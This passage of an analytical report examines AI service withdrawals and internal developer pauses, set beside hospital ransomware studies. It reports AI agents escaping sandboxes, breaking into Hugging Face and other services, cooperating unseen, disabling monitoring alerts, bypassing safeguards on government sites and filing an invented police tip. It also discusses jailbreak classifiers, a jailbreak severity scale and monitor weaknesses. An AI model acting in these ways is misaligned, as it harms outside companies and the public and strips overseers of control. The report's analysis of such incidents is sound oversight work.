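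Perez notes that this reopening happened in stages and depended on evidence. The order was a poor model for rules on restarting, because the restart condition seems to have emerged from the negotiations. According to early press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider unattainable. They eventually accepted a classifier that reliably blocks one known technique. If the letter had set that condition on 12 June, Anthropic could have started working to meet it that night.

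### More safety, less usefulness

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. This figure does not predict how the classifier would perform against a different technique. Even with that technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors use for suspicious patterns.

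In return, the classifier more often flags harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier, but doesn't say how much false alarms have increased or when they should fall.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to pass only requests that look clearly harmless, so they also block some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin. The margin was already wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users were complaining about it before the withdrawal.

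Suppose that 100 of every million coding requests are harmful. Suppose also that a narrow margin catches 90 of them and blocks 10,000 harmless requests, while a wide margin catches 99 and blocks 50,000. The wide margin blocks about 4,400 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. If each blocked harmless request delays a programmer by one minute, stopping one more harmful request takes about 74 hours of programmers' time. That is worthwhile if the request would have helped someone attack a power station, but not if any free model would have answered it.

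Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 limits the disruption, since most programmers still get a usable answer. In effect, the service runs in degraded mode only for those requests. But programmers who want the stronger model for that work cannot get it, so the return to service did not restore what they had before 12 June.

After the return, Anthropic published a description of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, in four categories:

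- **Prohibited use** covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** includes authorised attempts to break into a client's systems to test them. The classifiers block this work too, until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large share as part of the safety margin.
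- **Benign use**, such as debugging and applying software updates, should pass, and Anthropic counts any block as a probable false alarm.

Only the second category has anything like a restart condition. If Anthropic could verify that a user was a professional tester working with a client's permission, it could lift that restriction without changing the classifier's accuracy.

### A scale for jailbreaks

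The dispute was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no common way to measure that. Anthropic has drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners in Project Glasswing, and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as collaborators in its announcement. Jailbreaks are rated on four criteria, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

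| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow target | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | An attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

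Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick remedy or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it. This gives some protection against a developer understating a problem. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

The capability score depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

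Comparison with existing tools makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw a single model, since withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can use another. But the comparison can hide a general rise in danger. If all developers release models that can carry out the same new attack, each can score its own jailbreak at zero because the attack is already possible with the others. A government worried about the total risk would need a baseline that does not change as developers release new models.

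The scale might not have settled the June dispute. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding gave attackers no new capability and would rate CJS-0, yet the government treated it as grounds for removing two models. A shared scale would have given both sides a specific question to test: which other models could do the same things. It would not have measured how likely a worse jailbreak was.

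The scale also does not measure the harm of withdrawing a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary remedies as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It does not specify a level at which it would withdraw a model. An operator would still have to compare the score with what its customers would lose from a withdrawal, as in the expected-cost model.

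### Stopping a whole service, one function or one version

In earlier and smaller cases, the companies themselves decided what to stop, and what they stopped depended largely on where the fault lay.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, a change to an OpenAI server triggered a bug in redis-py, a program ChatGPT used to fetch stored user information. When ChatGPT cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer could go to the next person in the queue. Some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI took the whole service offline later that day, which was reasonable because the bug could affect any user and there was no safe older version to offer. It restored ChatGPT the same day and the conversation history afterwards, after fixing the bug and adding checks that stored data belonged to the person requesting it.

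OpenAI found only after taking the service offline that the bug might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The shutdown had therefore ended a more serious leak than the one that prompted it. An engineer who knows only that a service is showing data to the wrong people should consider that the problem may be worse than first reported.

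Google was able to restrict a single feature in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot produced inaccurate and sometimes offensive images of people. Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The feature was three weeks old, according to Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google disabled images of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. Gemini could still write text and draw other subjects. Google had no sound version of the feature to return to, and images of people came back only in late August, at first for paying users.

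xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, also restricted one function. On the night of 7 July 2025 it changed the instructions and code around Grok's public account on the social network X. The account began echoing extremist posts by users and published antisemitic replies, some of them praising Hitler. xAI later reported that the change had been active for 16 hours. It stopped the account's text replies, leaving it able to respond only with images, and removed the faulty code before restoring them within days. The underlying model was not the cause, so xAI did not have to replace it.

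On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when this fed their anger or encouraged rash decisions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

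OpenAI fixed the problem quickly but had missed a chance to avoid it. Before the release, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because automated tests looked good and users in a small trial preferred the new version, although asking people which answers they like is a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

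### When the service runs on

Anthropic did not withdraw anything when three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude in August and September 2025. The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong kind of server. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic began fixing the bugs in early September, about four weeks after the first one appeared.

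Stopping Sonnet 4 in early August would have been excessive, since more than 99% of requests were reaching the right server. The routing needed correcting, but the problem was hard to notice. According to Anthropic's postmortem, the company's tests missed the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The routing error was also one of three bugs, which produced different symptoms on different systems. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the bad answers hard to examine.

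For Fable 5, Anthropic made a different choice about privacy and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It admitted that this did real harm to its relations with them. A hospital could face the same choice with its appointment line, because staff who aren't allowed to read transcripts of patients' calls will find it harder to notice that the line has begun giving bad advice.

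A service can also become unavailable without anyone choosing to stop it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported several periods of higher error rates in ChatGPT, including one on 23 November that affected conversations with GPT-6, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Down?*. Engineers tried to fix these faults while the service ran. At the end of that month, Anthropic chose to pause the release of new models but left existing ones available, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported (pauses of this kind are discussed later).

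### How the cases compare

| Case | Time before action | What stopped | Fallback | Who decided | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | About 9 hours from the server change | The whole service | None | OpenAI | Same day; history later |
| Gemini, 2024 | 3 weeks from launch | Images of people | Text and other images | Google | About 6 months |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 2 to 3 days from release | The new version | The previous version | OpenAI | About a day |
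| Grok, 2025 | About 16 hours from the change | Text replies on X | Image replies | xAI | Days |
| Claude, 2025 | About 4 weeks from the first bug | Nothing | None needed | Anthropic | About 2 weeks of repairs |
| Fable 5, 2026 | 3 to 4 days from release | Two models, for everyone | Opus 4.8 | US government | 19 days |

The times to act are approximate, and most come from companies' own accounts of their mistakes. Still, a company seems to return to normal fastest when it has kept a version it trusts. OpenAI could reinstall the old GPT-4o in a day, whereas Google had to rebuild a feature that had never worked properly. Keeping the previous version ready to run is a small burden compared with either delay, but it doesn't help if that version has the same fault, as it did at Knight Capital.

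Outsiders detected many of the problems. Users complained publicly about Gemini, GPT-4o, Grok and Claude, and Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak in Fable 5. The users' complaints gave warning because the people affected could see the faults. A patient who hears confident but wrong advice about blood thinners may have no reason to complain until after the operation, so the hospital can't count on the same warning.

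OpenAI, Google and xAI each restored their product when they were satisfied with it. Anthropic could repair Fable 5 but had to convince several agencies before restarting it, although it said from the first evening that the service was safe enough to run. Outside approval guards against a company restarting too soon to please its customers. It can also keep a service offline after the danger has passed, especially when the agencies have set no deadline for their decision.

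## Case reports of pauses inside AI developers

Anthropic needed several agencies to agree before it could bring back Fable 5. Pausing a model that only the developer's staff use should be easier, because no customer loses a service and no outsider has to approve the restart. OpenAI paused internal work of this kind at least four times in 2026, and Anthropic restricted its own testing in October.

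Internal pauses still disrupt work, because the users are researchers and engineers, many of whom now work through AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every working day of the company's research staff. Several teams that held help sessions for colleagues with faulty experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. That team could start them again, but its colleagues have grown more dependent on agents, much as the hospital did on its appointment line.

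The developer bears the losses from delayed research, while an agent that gets out of a test can harm anyone. In the expected-cost model, an operator that bears only part of the harm stops too late. Finding out whether a model respects its limits requires running it, so a complete stop would also halt the safety tests needed to justify a restart.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Cost reported | Restart condition | End |
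|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Staff access to one model | Other models | None | Better results when replaying past failures | Limited access returned weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI, July | Code execution and internet tools for leading models in research | Runs without them | $4 million to $15 million for investigating (outside estimate) | Each job judged safe under new controls | In stages |
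| OpenAI, August | One kind of training; Astra work below a new security standard | Smaller runs, other research, products | "Great cost", with no total | Secure environments and more evidence of good behaviour | After two weeks for most training; later for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Less capable models; security tests | None | Gap closed and defences tested again | 1 October |
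| Anthropic, October | Live internet access in internal tests | Offline tests | None | Safeguards and monitoring shown to be reliable | No date set |

### A model withdrawn from staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, a result OpenAI announced in the spring. The company gave some of its staff access and monitored how the model behaved. Earlier models gave up at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, so the company withdrew the model.

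Engineers then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. If the monitor detects signs that the model is crossing a boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and decides whether to continue.

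This is a much smaller pause than withdrawing the model, and it leaves everyone else's work running. Its weakness is that the user who wants the result also decides whether to restart the session. Requiring a second person's approval would be a better safeguard for sessions that could do serious damage, but excessive for every false alarm.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on a machine. The command did no damage only because it happened to time out. The replays did not exactly match the original situations, because the model does not act the same way every time and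 engineers could not fully reconstruct the original conditions.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following several weeks. It deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt less often. The account doesn't include a detection rate, the length of the withdrawal or an estimate of the work lost, but it does show a developer withdrawing a valuable internal tool before an outsider demanded it.

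### July: restrictions after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. On the same day, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service used for training, which runs programs in separate compartments. During a test earlier that month, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had also broken into four other services.

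According to its statement of 18 August, OpenAI paused leading models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code. Staff then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time, letting some resume under the new controls and requiring changes to others.

When an operator does not know which part of a system is sound, it makes sense to begin with a broad stop, then run in a degraded mode with new protection, and then decide about the rest individually. The Irish health service also began with a broad stop, but it had no quick way to restore a safe part of its systems.

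OpenAI used far less computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, while teams adapted to the new environment. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Nobody outside the company knows the full cost, which would include engineers' time and delayed experiments.

Work on safeguards continued during the restrictions. OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra, and until 6 August most of the computing for experiments with Astra-class models went to testing the security improvements. Stopping these tests too would have saved little time, because OpenAI needed their results before it could safely resume the other experiments.

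The restrictions came after companies had already been attacked, so they could only prevent further attacks. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the agents had been cooperating for months before the attack without employees' knowledge. The company had monitored the training and internal use it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model had tools. The long delay in the July incident was therefore in discovering the problem.

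### August: moving the safety work first

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of cyberattack ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI paused them because early tests suggested this ability, before Astra had done any known harm. The company stressed that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

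Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Other research and product work continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs tested the safeguards and produced evidence about how the models behaved.

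Many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work (alignment means making AI systems behave as intended). This makes sense if the results help decide whether the other jobs can resume. But claims that work is safety research need some checking, because a team that wants its work back early has a reason to describe it that way, and an experiment that teaches a model to follow long instructions can make it both safer and more capable.

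OpenAI has published figures on how the Astra restrictions affected its research. In the week after 7 August, computing for Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing for this work, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

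The restriction therefore disrupted research less than the loss of Astra work suggests, because researchers found other uses for the processors. The effect on safety may also have been smaller. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the measurement comes from a company that wanted the restriction to work, and that even there the computing shifted to other work. Moving to weaker models reduces the danger that Astra posed, but it does less about the danger seen in July, when other models carried out the attack. The new controls on those models therefore mattered as much as the pause.

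OpenAI required stronger evidence that models behave as intended, as well as tested safeguards, before restarting its most advanced training. It did not publish a measure of how strong the evidence had to be. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. Without a list of which measures addressed which danger, outsiders cannot tell whether a two-week pause was long enough.

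### The cost of watching

Part of the August programme was meant to reduce the need for long pauses. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events.

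OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors, though the figure varies widely between jobs. If the system covered half the company's computing for running models, that total would rise by about 10%. The company has not disclosed the share it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and says it will not pass the cost on to customers.

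If a paused project's processors stood idle, a 14-day pause would lose about as much computing as 70 days of monitoring would use at 20% overhead. In August most of the processors stayed in use, so a pause lost less computing than that, although researchers still lost time on the projects they thought most valuable. For work that will run for months, monitoring is better than pausing only if it catches most problems and somebody acts on the alerts.

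OpenAI also adopted a rule for acting on them. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because doubt is enough reason to pause, nobody has to estimate a probability the way the hospital's engineer did.

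### 20 September: the alert and the stop

The rule was tested a month later, when an agent that was supposed to work without the live internet during a training run reached a public chatbot and began asking it questions. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's incident report.

| Time | Event | Since the first outside answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first answer from outside | |
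| 10:02 | The monitor raises its highest alert | 12 minutes |
| 10:05 | A reviewer acknowledges the alert | 15 minutes |
| 12:34 | Staff end the run by hand | 2 hours 44 minutes |

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports the same intervals. The monitor issued its alert in less than the 30 minutes OpenAI had aimed for, and the reviewer responded quickly even though it was a Sunday. However, the time from acknowledgement to termination was about ten times as long as all the earlier steps combined.

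Under the August rule, the teams should have paused the run by about 10:32 unless they had shown that the alert was false. The alert was true, but the run continued for another two hours. The delay seems to have done little harm. OpenAI described the incident as much less severe than its earlier ones, and the agent's questions mostly concerned the research puzzle it was trying to solve. But at 10:05 the staff did not know that the harm would be small, and an agent attacking another company could have done far more harm in two and a half hours.

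#### Did an automatic stop fail?

OpenAI acknowledged in its report that the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and that this caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped, according to Rediff, an Indian news site that quotes the report at length.

Some coverage goes further. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) has a headline about a failed kill switch, and NDTV Profit describes an automated safety switch that did not go off. Those descriptions are fair shorthand, but the quoted wording does not identify the fault. The monitor may never have sent a stop command, the command may have had no effect, or nobody may have connected this run to the mechanism. Each fault would need a different repair. For instance, fixing only a broken command would leave any unconnected runs without an automatic stop.

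#### Why detection was faster

The monitor could raise the alert by itself, but once the automatic stop had not worked, someone had to decide to end the run. That failure may also have misled the people deciding, because someone who expects dangerous runs to be stopped automatically can reasonably take a continuing run as a sign that no danger has been detected. This is one possible explanation for the confusion that OpenAI reported, and it would mean that expecting an automatic stop delayed the human decision.

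The August rule may have contributed. Under the published version, three teams are paged and "those teams" are expected to pause the activity, but no one person is named as having to do it. When three teams share a duty, there is a risk that no one will carry it out, as in the nuclear control room that two people left at once. OpenAI may have assigned the duty more precisely in private.

OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe enough, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false, but the second held. Neither covered what would happen after detection. To show that harm would be limited, the safety case also needed to specify who or what would end the run within a stated time, with evidence from drills that they could.

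Infobae observes that an automatic brake will also act on false alarms, while one that waits for a person takes as long as the person does. A developer could combine the two as the monitor for OpenAI's long-running model does, by pausing a session first and asking the user afterwards. If a training run produced one false alert a day and reviewers took the full 30 minutes to clear it, pausing automatically each time would stop the run for about 2% of the day. That seems a small loss when the run might otherwise continue unsafely for hours, provided that it can resume from where it stopped.

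### Eleven days to restart

OpenAI ended the affected run and said it would not resume training that model, even though the training already penalised this behaviour correctly. TechSpot reports that the company planned a new run with further alignment work. OpenAI had in effect concluded that restoring the network controls would not be enough for a model that had learned to test them.

The company also paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. According to the incident report, OpenAI had to confirm that the gap was closed and carry out more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses) before restarting. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes a separate, vaguer statement, in which OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected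 to pause again as AI develops.

The same report connects the pause with OpenAI's disclosure hours earlier, on 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents acted beyond their instructions on government websites. The incident report attributes the pause to the events of 20 September. Both may have influenced the decision, but the stated repairs and tests relate only to the 20 September incident.

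OpenAI first added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the agent's access. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. Some of these weaknesses let agents escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut down runs.

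The exercise shows why a pause on everything can be too broad. Agents searched for the weaknesses, so a ban on running any agent would have removed one of the best ways to check whether agents were contained. The exercise also suggests that the first repair would not have been enough to justify restarting. If OpenAI had closed the gap from 20 September and resumed the next day, the other weaknesses would have remained.

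Training and internal use of the most capable models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says this was 11 days after the pause began, counting from the day of the incident. In its report of 25 September, the company says that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, so some work may have been paused for less time. OpenAI has given no figure for the research it lost.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training restarted without internet access. The service therefore came back in a degraded mode, without a function that some research had relied on. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

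### Anthropic takes its tests offline

Anthropic similarly restricted internet access in its internal AI evaluations after reviewing its records. On 9 October it reported that its Claude models had sometimes bypassed safeguards or ignored instructions on real websites during internal work, including sites run by government agencies. In one case a model submitted an online police tip containing invented information. The site flagged the tip as spam and did not forward it. Anthropic considered the practical effects minimal and much less serious than those of the incidents it had disclosed in July and September, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

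In response, Anthropic extended its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. It moved some public evaluations offline and stopped using others. Anthropic plans to keep the restrictions until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Meanwhile, it is reading more transcripts and repairing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around the limits on their tools.

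Most evaluations can continue under this restriction, so it disrupts less work than a halt would. Its main drawback may be less accurate results. A model that fills in a form on a stored copy of a website cannot send it to a real police force, but researchers also learn less about how the model behaves on live sites, where customers will use it. Anthropic may have to accept this for a time, because a test should not harm people who never agreed to take part.

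Going offline protects outsiders only if the isolation works. The OpenAI agent in September was also using a stored copy of the web when it found a way out of its isolation. An operator that removes internet access still needs a monitor to check that the access is gone, and a way to end the test quickly if it is not.

Anthropic tested its new detection and blocking tools on the cases it had reported, and the tools stopped every one. Like the result for Fable 5's new classifier, this is weak evidence about misbehaviour the company has not seen. A stricter restart condition would test the tools on cases their developers had never seen and set a minimum share for the tools to catch.

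Anthropic's pause on new releases at the end of November had a different cost, because it made customers wait for improvements.

### Evidence from outside the companies

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that paused. OpenAI chose the figures on Astra's computing, estimated the cost of monitoring and decided that its September conditions had been met. Anthropic judged how much harm its models had done and will judge when live tests are safe. A bad judgement could harm people at other companies, as happened in July, but those people have no part in the decision to restart.

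METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier in 2026. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

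This gap matters for the restart in October. OpenAI offered the reassurance that its red-teaming had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is useful evidence if the monitors are sound. But OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents doing internal coding work had weakened and switched off alerts in a monitoring system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). Before treating a lack of alerts as grounds for a restart, a developer would need someone to test the alerts from outside the system that the agents can change.

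## Statistical studies of interruptions and of AI incidents

Statistical studies compare many patients, users or incidents, whereas a case report covers one operator, usually one whose incident went badly. Ideally, a study also includes a similar group that no interruption affected, so that researchers can estimate how much harm the interruption did. The best measurements of this kind come from hospitals. There are fewer studies of AI services, and they measure outages much better than wrong answers.

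### Deaths in hospitals that lose their computers

Economists have estimated how many patients die because of ransomware attacks like the one on the Irish health service. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a list of attacks on US hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier working paper from the same study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, counts 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

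The study looks at patients who were already in bed when an attack began, because neither they nor the hospital could have anticipated it. But these patients are sicker than average, since people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. The comparison therefore takes three steps:

1. At the attacked hospitals, take the death rate of patients who were in bed when the attack began. Subtract the death rate of those whose stays began in the previous five weeks and had already ended.
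2. Do the same, for the same dates, at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state that were not under attack.
3. Subtract the second result from the first.

The remaining difference is the effect of the attack, provided that the two groups of hospitals would otherwise have followed the same pattern. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay also compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. *Hacked to Pieces?* gives both results in its published appendix.

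| Comparison group | Admissions studied | Average death rate in hospital | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 278,301 | 3.74% | 1.27 percentage points |
| Hospitals attacked later | 1,438,350 | 3.64% | 1.40 percentage points |

The lower estimate means one additional death for about every 79 Medicare patients in hospital when the attack starts, an increase in deaths of about a third. Its margin of error runs from 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points, so an effect is likely but its size is uncertain.

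Some checks support the result. The first estimate is 1.18 points before adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and treatment, and barely changes afterward. In the working paper, McGlave and colleagues found a larger increase in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption caused the deaths. The increase was also larger for Black patients, at more than two points.

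Other checks are less reassuring. Without the two largest attacks, the first estimate falls to 1.15 points and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The working paper's figure for a similar comparison was only 0.77 points. It also found no increase in deaths within 30 days, so some patients who died in hospital during the attack may otherwise have died soon after going home.

The study helps explain why it was weak reassurance when the Irish health service said there was no indication of any deaths. In a hospital with 300 such patients, about 11 would normally die before discharge, compared with about 15 under the estimated effect of an attack. The normal number varies by several from one period to the next, so doctors looking at individual cases could easily miss the difference.

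### What the hospital estimate includes

The estimate measures the effect of a whole attack, which involves much more than a planned stop. A hospital may lose its records, scanners and telephones without warning while staff are also dealing with criminals. According to the working paper, revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week, and the number of emergency patients arriving by ambulance fell by 26%. The number of clinicians at work did not change detectably, so a staff shortage does not explain these declines. According to the published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), overall patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

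Attacks also differ greatly in severity. According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, nearly 75% of attacks on hospitals affected patient care in some way. The average therefore understates the harm of a severe attack and overstates that of a mild one.

Some of the harm comes from the failure of systems not usually considered medical. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of case studies and social media posts, describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it had lost the digital records showing that its instruments were sterile. Staff elsewhere reported broken pagers and door locks, and said that the loss of networked laboratory fridges affected the supply of blood products. A downtime plan that covers only patients' records would miss all of these problems.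 Social media posts can't show how common they are, but are useful for finding dependencies to add to a plan.

Stopping one appointment line, while a nurse takes urgent calls, should do far less harm than an attack of this kind. The estimate is more relevant to a hospital considering switching everything off, but it combines the harm done by the attackers with the harm done by the hospital's own decision to disconnect working systems. A manager choosing whether to disconnect needs a separate estimate of the harm from disconnecting.

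The working paper also estimates that an attack costs the hospital about $1.5 million in lost revenue on average, or 0.66% of a year's income, excluding the cost of investigation, repairs and legal claims. A hospital that counted only lost revenue would treat the outage as a modest expense, which is another reason not to base the decision on the operator's own losses.

### Crowding at neighbouring hospitals

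When a hospital turns ambulances away, its patients go elsewhere. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,857 visits to two San Diego emergency departments before, during and after a ransomware attack on another company's four hospitals on 1 May 2021. The disruption lasted four weeks, which the researchers compared with the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

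| At the two neighbouring departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Median stay of patients later admitted | 614 minutes | 822 minutes | 680 minutes |
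| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The departments protected the most urgent care. Stroke patients did not wait longer for a scan, even though the number of confirmed strokes more than doubled. The crowding mainly affected other patients, and many more of them gave up and left.

The study's main weakness is that it compares the same departments at different times and has no separate comparison group. Visits stayed well above their earlier level after the attacked hospitals had recovered, which suggests that something else, such as the season, also increased them. Daily visits during the attack were only 5% higher than in the weeks afterwards, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The increase in ambulance arrivals is more convincing because most of it disappeared when the other hospitals reopened.

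Dameff and colleagues did not measure deaths. In the larger national study, Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. They estimated an increase of 0.13 points for hospitals in the same region, with a margin of error that extends to about 0.4, which limits the possible harm to neighbours but does not rule it out. An increase within that range would be small for each patient but could add up, because a region's other hospitals have many more beds than the one under attack.

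The length of the outage probably matters too. The 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted more than 80 hospitals in the UK's National Health Service, but defenders halted it in less than 24 hours. An analysis cited by Dameff and colleagues found no difference in deaths, despite fewer admissions and emergency visits. This is consistent with hospitals being able to manage without much of their technology for a day but not for weeks. However, the studies used different methods in different countries, so they don't show how long hospitals can manage.

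### When ChatGPT was unavailable

The best-known measurements of AI interruptions come from Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and from ChatGPT's outages. These early measurements date from a time when most users asked a chatbot questions and did the rest of the work themselves.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing website, in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the country banned ChatGPT, then recovered. This amounts to a loss of about one day's work per developer.

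Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some developers had probably regained access to ChatGPT. The recovery therefore does not show that the developers had learned to work without AI. The outage lasted longer for those who did not get around the ban. The finding also suggests that when an operator withdraws a service, users may replace it with something the operator cannot monitor.

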